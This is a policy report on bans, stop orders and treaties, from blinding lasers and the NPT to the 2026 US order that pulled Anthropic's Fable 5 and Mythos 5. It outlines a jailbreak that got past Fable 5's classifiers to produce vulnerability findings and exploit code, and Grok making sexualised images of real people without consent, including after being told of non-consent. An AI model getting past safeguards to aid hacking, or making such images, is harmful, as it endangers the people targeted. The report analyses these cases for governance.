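Bans and stop orders both need a clear definition of the forbidden activity, someone within legal reach who can stop it, and a way to detect violations. Officials issuing a stop order already know the product and the company, but they must decide what justifies stopping that product and not its competitors, and what the company must do to start again. Lawmakers writing a ban have to describe products that don't exist yet without also banning useful ones, and they must rely on people unknown to officials to obey it.

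### Blinding lasers and edited embryos

In October 1995 governments agreed a protocol on blinding lasers, as part of a UN convention on especially cruel weapons. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Blindness counts as permanent only if it is irreversible and leaves vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. The ban doesn't cover blinding a soldier incidentally, for example while aiming a laser at the enemy's optical equipment, so armies could keep the lasers they valued most. The protocol also doesn't forbid developing or owning blinding weapons, and it provides for no inspections.

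More than 100 states have joined the ban on blinding laser weapons. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system in the same month that states agreed to the ban, which is decent evidence that the negotiations changed behaviour. Armies have not regularly used blinding lasers since, but they had other ways to disable soldiers, and some might have dropped these weapons without a ban.

Bans on editing heritable human genes are mostly national. Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. China's rule dated from 2003 but carried no specific criminal penalty. The scientist He Jiankui edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and his work led to births in 2018. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising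 medicine illegally and found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. He was sentenced to three years in prison and fined 3 million yuan, about $430,000. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in its own right.

The punishment was severe enough to deter most scientists, and nobody publicly reported another birth from an edited embryo in the next six years. But the authorities learned of He Jiankui's work only when it became public, so a more discreet clinic might have escaped notice. National bans also don't apply in other countries. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million in funding, had looked into working in countries that allow embryo editing, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company said it was still doing research.

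### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards.

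Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

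Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

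The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. This included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

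On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter also confined Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

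### What the order achieved and what it cost

The government's case rested largely on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had called models of the Mythos class too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from those models' abilities. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that another official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If the jailbreak had opened all of Mythos's hacking abilities to the public, even a short delay could have been very valuable.

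The public evidence suggests that Amazon's researchers got little from Fable 5 that other models couldn't provide. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the tests on other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom the company had shown Amazon's report, also found the government's response out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

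Stopping one product removes only the risk it adds to what attackers can already do with other products. For the Amazon technique, that added risk was apparently close to zero. The order may still have prevented attackers from finding a more serious jailbreak during those 19 days, but nobody has published evidence of such a jailbreak, or an account of what officials did in that time to strengthen the government's defences.

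The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion, if correct, was a stronger reason to restrict who could use Mythos than to withdraw Fable 5 from the general public. CEPA, a Washington foreign-policy institute, published a commentary doubting that the order denied China much, since China had recently announced programs with similar abilities to find vulnerabilities.

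The harms are easier to identify than the benefits, though nobody has reliably measured them. Customers lost a product they had built into their work, and defenders lost their best tool for finding flaws before attackers did. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Allies also lost access, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that other countries would now see dependence on American AI as a liability and build their own.

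On the four-step yardstick, compliance was immediate and went further than the order required, since Americans also lost access. The order also changed behaviour. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and agreed to closer government testing, and other developers learned that the same could happen to them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). No public evidence shows that the order itself reduced harm, though earlier government access to dangerous models could eventually prevent more harm than the shutdown did.

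### Whether the order was lawful and fair

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately, and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds problems with both of the letter's legal grounds. One was a rule against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreign person in the world. The other was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process attached to that power. Kessler later said that there had been no review by other agencies and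 that the law didn't require one.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had long held that remote access to computing was not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that under BIS's own rules, potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. The government's best reply is that a developer can copy some of a model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct some of the original code from it.

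Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's legal position. He thought some of the models' answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. That could justify blocking particular outputs, or even all foreign access if the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole, not for particular outputs. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order but dropped the case when access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the case did not settle the question.

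Even if the order was lawful, the lack of a published standard was a serious fault in the process. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council proposed that officials publish their criteria, put their findings in writing, tell Congress within 48 hours, and let any emergency order expire after 30 days unless they have new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened this order, which lasted 19 days, but published criteria might have, by giving both sides something specific to argue about.

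Clear criteria would also have helped the government answer the charge of retaliation. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government took no action against GPT-5.5. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling concerned the supply-chain label and does not establish why Commerce acted. But it makes the suspicion of retaliation reasonable, and the government has published little to dispel it.

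### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority had handled an earlier stop order more openly. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models, did not tell people about it, and did not check users' ages. It also cited a leak ten days earlier that exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Within two weeks the authority published conditions and a deadline for meeting them, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

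By then OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data and had given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's permission. OpenAI said it couldn't correct false statements about people, so it let them request deletion instead. These changes gave people more control, but a child could still enter a false age, and OpenAI had already trained its models on the data. No one measured whether fewer people suffered harm. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over some of the original problems. The company called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

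The order was much more effective at changing OpenAI's policies than at keeping Italians off ChatGPT, because many users got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for evading internet blocks rose.

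### Sexualised images made with Grok

The harm was much more visible in the Grok case. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not show how many of the people pictured consented.

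On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on the network. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing such images, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. By early February, Indonesia and Malaysia had restored access after receiving assurances from X.

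The flood of public images subsided. The New York Times reported a sharp drop after the first restriction, before any country had blocked the service, although the threat of official action was already clear. In private conversations, the chatbot was still willing to make such images. Reuters reporters gave it photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it that the person did not consent. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later in the month:

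45 ÷ 55 ≈ 82%; 29 ÷ 43 ≈ 67%

With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance. Harm almost certainly decreased on the public network, where strangers could see the pictures and share them, but xAI had not removed the ability that caused the harm.

National blocks alone could not have solved the problem. Blocking Grok in Indonesia does little to protect a woman in Jakarta if someone abroad can still use it to edit her photograph. The most useful step was for xAI to change the system for everyone, which it had reason to do because regulators in several large markets were acting at once.

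### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union has since adopted a standing ban that covers this kind of case. Its AI Act already prohibited several uses of AI from February 2025, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school (with medical and safety exceptions), and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Companies that break these prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake intimate images of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The new ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

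The ban is too new to measure its effect. Its target is more definite than that of many AI rules, since the images have identifiable victims who can complain. It is harder to define how the ban should treat general image editors, which can do the same thing as a nudification app when their safeguards fail, as Grok's did. Regulators have good legal reach over large companies, and they can press the app stores, payment firms and web hosts that small apps depend on to drop those apps.

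Bans are much harder to enforce on image models that people can download. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of specific real people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. Making a new variant could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. No company sees what someone does with such a model at home. The AI Act generally places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the police would have to rely on criminal laws about the images themselves.

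Removing the files from websites helps only partly. Civitai, the site that hosted most of the variants in the study, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. Still, a ban that removes the easy apps could prevent much harm, because many people who make these images are casual users, such as teenagers targeting classmates, and some of them won't bother to install a model. Such a ban would be much less effective against a skilled attacker who wants a model for help with hacking, because the attacker needs only one working copy.

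## What arms control and environmental treaties achieved

A government can fine or close a company that breaks a national ban, but states that sign a treaty have no government above them. They join only if they choose to, and if one cheats, the others have to decide whether to respond.

### What 224 studies found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues assessed how well treaties work in general, with the method medical researchers use to combine drug trials. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with Poirier, only about 82 of those studies gave enough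 detail for the team to pool their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured things as different as child labour and trade, so the team needed a common scale. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), proposed dividing each treaty's effect by how much the outcome normally varies. If countries' human rights scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and members of a treaty score 2 points higher than non-members, the effect is 0.2, which counts as small. The final study used z-statistics, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman). A z-statistic is the effect divided by the uncertainty of the estimate. It measures how clearly the effect differs from zero, so even a tiny effect can have a high z-statistic if a study measures it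 precisely.

Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules were not linked to better results. This is a reason to want penalties in a treaty, but it doesn't prove they would help, because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply.

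The study is weakest on the treaties that matter most for dangerous technologies. Security treaties are especially hard to study because few countries ever start a nuclear or biological weapons programme, and those that do keep it secret. The study also covers only 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, an average of fewer than nine in each of six fields. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may lack rigorous studies. A field's average can also hide one great success among many failures.

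The effects were largest around the signing of a treaty, much smaller at ratification, and absent when the treaty took legal force. The researchers conclude that negotiating a treaty may influence governments more than the law itself does. But the sulphur protocol discussed earlier shows the same pattern, and the countries that signed it may already have been cutting their emissions.

### When cheating pays

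A government comes out ahead by breaking a treaty if

*G* > *p* × *C*

where *G* is what it gains by cheating, *p* is the chance that others find out, and *C* is the cost they would then impose. If nobody punishes cheats, *C* is zero, and even perfect inspectors make no difference. That may be why the researchers found a link with enforcement but not with oversight. If the chance of detection is 5%, the punishment has to be at least 20 times the gain. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* adds that detection must also come early enough for others to respond.

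| Treaty | What it forbids | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for five states | International Atomic Energy Agency | Whatever the UN Security Council or individual states impose |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Loss of voting rights, referral to the UN |
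| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Making or keeping biological weapons | Nobody | A complaint to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Making or consuming ozone-destroying chemicals above a falling limit | Members report, and scientists sample the air | Loss of trade and funding |

The first two are also models for AI proposals such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

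### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members. The treaty allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons, but they promise to work towards disarmament and to help the other members with peaceful nuclear technology. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

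Each state without nuclear weapons tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. If some material is missing, the state may have diverted it to a bomb. These checks work well for material that a state declares, but before the 1990s inspectors rarely looked beyond it.

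After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. They already knew that Iraq had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which it had imported as reactor fuel, but not about the sites where it was trying to enrich its own. The agency counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, experts later estimated that Iraq might have been less than a year from a nuclear test.

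The IAEA then began checking whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement, gives inspectors more information and access in countries that have concluded it, and CSIS counted 133 of them. The agency still largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. But inspectors who returned to Iraq before the 2003 war correctly found no active weapons programmes, contradicting the US government.

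Inspectors detected North Korea's violation of the NPT, but nobody stopped it. In 1992 their samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, then froze its reactor under a 1994 deal with the United States. The deal collapsed, and in 2003 North Korea left the treaty, which allows any member to withdraw with three months' notice. The country tested a bomb in 2006. International sanctions have since cost North Korea a great deal, but it has kept its weapons.

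No other member has left the NPT. CSIS counts nine nuclear-armed states today, five more than in 1963 but far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared. The gap between Kennedy's figure and today's count is weak evidence for the treaty, because he was describing a danger, not predicting what would happen without an NPT.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) made a better comparison, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with similar countries that had not joined. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14% chance for a member. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship.

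The comparison can't fully account for how much each government wanted a bomb, because governments that want one have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their finding, but wanting a bomb is probably the largest factor. Their result makes it likely that the NPT reduced proliferation, but the true effect could be much smaller than sixfold.

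The treaty is now under strain over Iran. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA can't verify what happened to the country's stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In September 2026 the agency passed a resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council (Xinhua's *Iran's Assembly of Experts calls for review of NPT withdrawal* (2026)). In November Iranian lawmakers were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)).

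American officials say Iran was violating the treaty long before the attacks. Iran says it can't discuss inspections while under threat of further attacks. Whoever is right, the bombing raised the penalty for suspected cheating (*C* in the formula above) but made actual cheating harder to detect (lowering *p*).

Members also disagree about disarmament, the nuclear powers' half of the bargain. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986, but most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. In May 2026 the members' five-yearly review conference failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The immediate obstacle was a sentence about Iran, but an earlier draft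 had also lost much of its language on disarmament. The treaty remains in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the NPT because it makes no exception for the great powers. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons ingredients. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

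Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Few arms control treaties have eliminated so much of a weapon under international inspection.

Inspectors can only watch a country destroy the chemical weapons it admits to having. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin again in 2017, and chlorine several times. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war, about 90% of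 them after August 2013. Most involved chlorine, which Syria could legally keep because water treatment and industry need it.

Syria's allies made punishment difficult. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a small penalty for a government fighting for its survival. After that government fell in December 2024, the new one invited the inspectors in. In February 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was still calling for international help to destroy the remaining weapons.

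Small amounts are even harder to control. A country could destroy more than 99.99% of its nerve agent and still have plenty for an assassination. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. They survived, but a woman who came across the discarded poison died. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning with a similar agent in 2020. Britain blamed the Russian state for the attack on Skripal, and Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings.

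The convention therefore did far more to remove the stockpiles needed for large-scale chemical warfare than to prevent smaller attacks. Removing them was valuable. In the 1980s, when Iraq had a large arsenal and no such convention existed, a single attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed up to 5,000 people.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many members as the NPT, but no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

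The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was expanding its own biological weapons programme around the time the treaty took effect in 1975. It did so through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian drug and vaccine research centres. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use as weapons.

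In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but couldn't inspect the site. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to show only after the Soviet Union collapsed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. In 1989 a senior scientist from Biopreparat, an agency in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and revealed the programme's scale. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

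Without inspections, countries that complied also couldn't prove it. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Soviet scientists who believed this could think of their own work as defensive.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching violators. The objection had some merit, because a factory can use the same tanks to make vaccine one month and a weapon the next. But inspectors in Iraq, who had much greater powers after the Gulf War, noticed that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological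 weapons. Inspections can therefore help uncover a biological weapons program, but they probably require more access than most governments would grant unless they had recently been defeated in a war.

By the four-step yardstick, the Biological Weapons Convention was widely adopted, but the behaviour of its worst known violator got worse. No country has openly used biological weapons in war since 1975, though the convention isn't the only reason, since these weapons are unpredictable and can infect the attacker's own troops.

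### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

The original Montreal Protocol only required members to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s, which would not have saved the ozone layer. But members could tighten the schedule by a vote that bound everyone, without ratifying a new treaty. Kalfagianni and Young note that members could also add new families of chemicals. Rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs by 1996, and the rest of the world by 2010.

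The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members could not import CFCs from non-members and later stopped exporting CFCs to them. Members could also refuse non-members' products that contained CFCs, which threatened countries hoping to export refrigerators or cars. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, help from a fund that has since approved more than $4 billion for replacing equipment.

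Industry was close to having substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted controls for years but announced in 1988 that it would phase out production. Controls also created a market for alternatives in which DuPont could expect to do well. Some of those alternatives turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut them too.

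Air measurements exposed cheating on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty's members reported almost no production. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

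The Montreal Protocol does well on all four steps of the yardstick. Every UN member has joined, and members have phased out more than 99% of the production and use of ozone-destroying substances, according to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

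Scientists can estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol much more reliably than what would have happened without the NPT, because ozone chemistry is better understood than the motives of governments. In a 2009 study, the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues calculated that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year. Some countries would surely have restricted CFCs without a treaty, so the protocol probably prevented only part of that loss.

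### Did members only promise what they already wanted?

If *G* is negative, a state loses by cheating even when nobody punishes it. Scholars say a treaty among such states "screens" its members, meaning it selects states that would have complied anyway and does not constrain them.

Political scientists tested this idea on an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict certain currency payments. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that the rule mostly screened for countries that would have complied anyway. In reply, Simmons and Hopkins compared closely matched countries in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) and found that the rule both screened countries and constrained their behavior.

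The four treaties above suggest a similar mixture. Screening explains much of the destruction of chemical weapons, because Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of the ageing American stockpile, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to deep cuts in 1990. It doesn't explain what happened in India or Syria. India declared in 1992 that it had no chemical weapons, but after joining the convention it admitted to having about 1,000 tonnes, which it destroyed under inspection by 2009. Syria gave up most of its stock under threat of attack.

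Some states also joined the NPT reluctantly. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had not ratified the treaty. South Korea, which had a secret weapons programme, ratified in 1975 and later gave up the programme under American pressure. This is evidence that the treaty constrained South Korea, though much of the pressure came from the United States, which it depended on for its defence. It is also a mistake to assume that a government wants to comply with a treaty it signs, as the Soviet biological programme shows.

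The United States had good reason to cut CFCs even without the Montreal Protocol. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring Americans benefits worth about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted, or about $3.6 trillion if others joined. The benefits came mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The exact figures depend on how the agency valued lives far in the future, but the estimated benefit of acting alone was over 60 times the cost. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries' early cuts went beyond what the protocol required, which suggests that they too would have made some cuts without it.

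China and India had less to gain because their people are on average less prone to skin cancer, and they also wanted cheap refrigerators. Both refused to join in 1987 but joined soon after members agreed to create the fund. If they had stayed out and expanded their production, they could eventually have cancelled out much of what the first members achieved.

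## International agreements on AI and how they could be checked

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may become or how much compute a developer may use to train it. Governments have signed several declarations on AI safety and one convention on AI and human rights, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI incidents. None of these agreements lets inspectors into a data centre. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check whether developers were complying with a limit on AI development, if governments agreed on one.

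### Summit declarations

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, which included the United States and China, recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The declaration isn't binding and sets no limits.

Later summits added little. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds for severe risks, but China did not join them. Companies made separate promises there. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, adopted no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it too was voluntary.

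The clearest change since the Bletchley summit is that governments have built institutes to test AI models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed within about a year. The summits probably sped this up, although Britain had formed its testing team months earlier. No public evidence shows that a summit declaration made any developer delay or change a model.

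### A convention and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty devoted to AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by giving people a way to challenge decisions that harm their rights. The United States, Britain and the EU signed early, but signatories are bound by these duties only once they ratify the treaty. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it did not have them by the end of 2025.

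The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets members exempt work that protects national security and choose how to apply it to private companies. Members report on their progress, but nobody inspects them. No one has shown that the convention affects behaviour, and an effect would be hard to detect because most signatories already had human rights laws.

The UN General Assembly passed its first general resolution on AI in March 2024, but its resolutions are only recommendations. In 2025 it created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can give orders to governments or companies. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump told other leaders in November that the United States opposed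 global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Since 2014, governments have also discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, under the same UN convention that bans blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. They produced 11 non-binding principles in 2019 but no treaty by the end of 2025. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Meanwhile, Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can home in on a target after losing contact with their operators.

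### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

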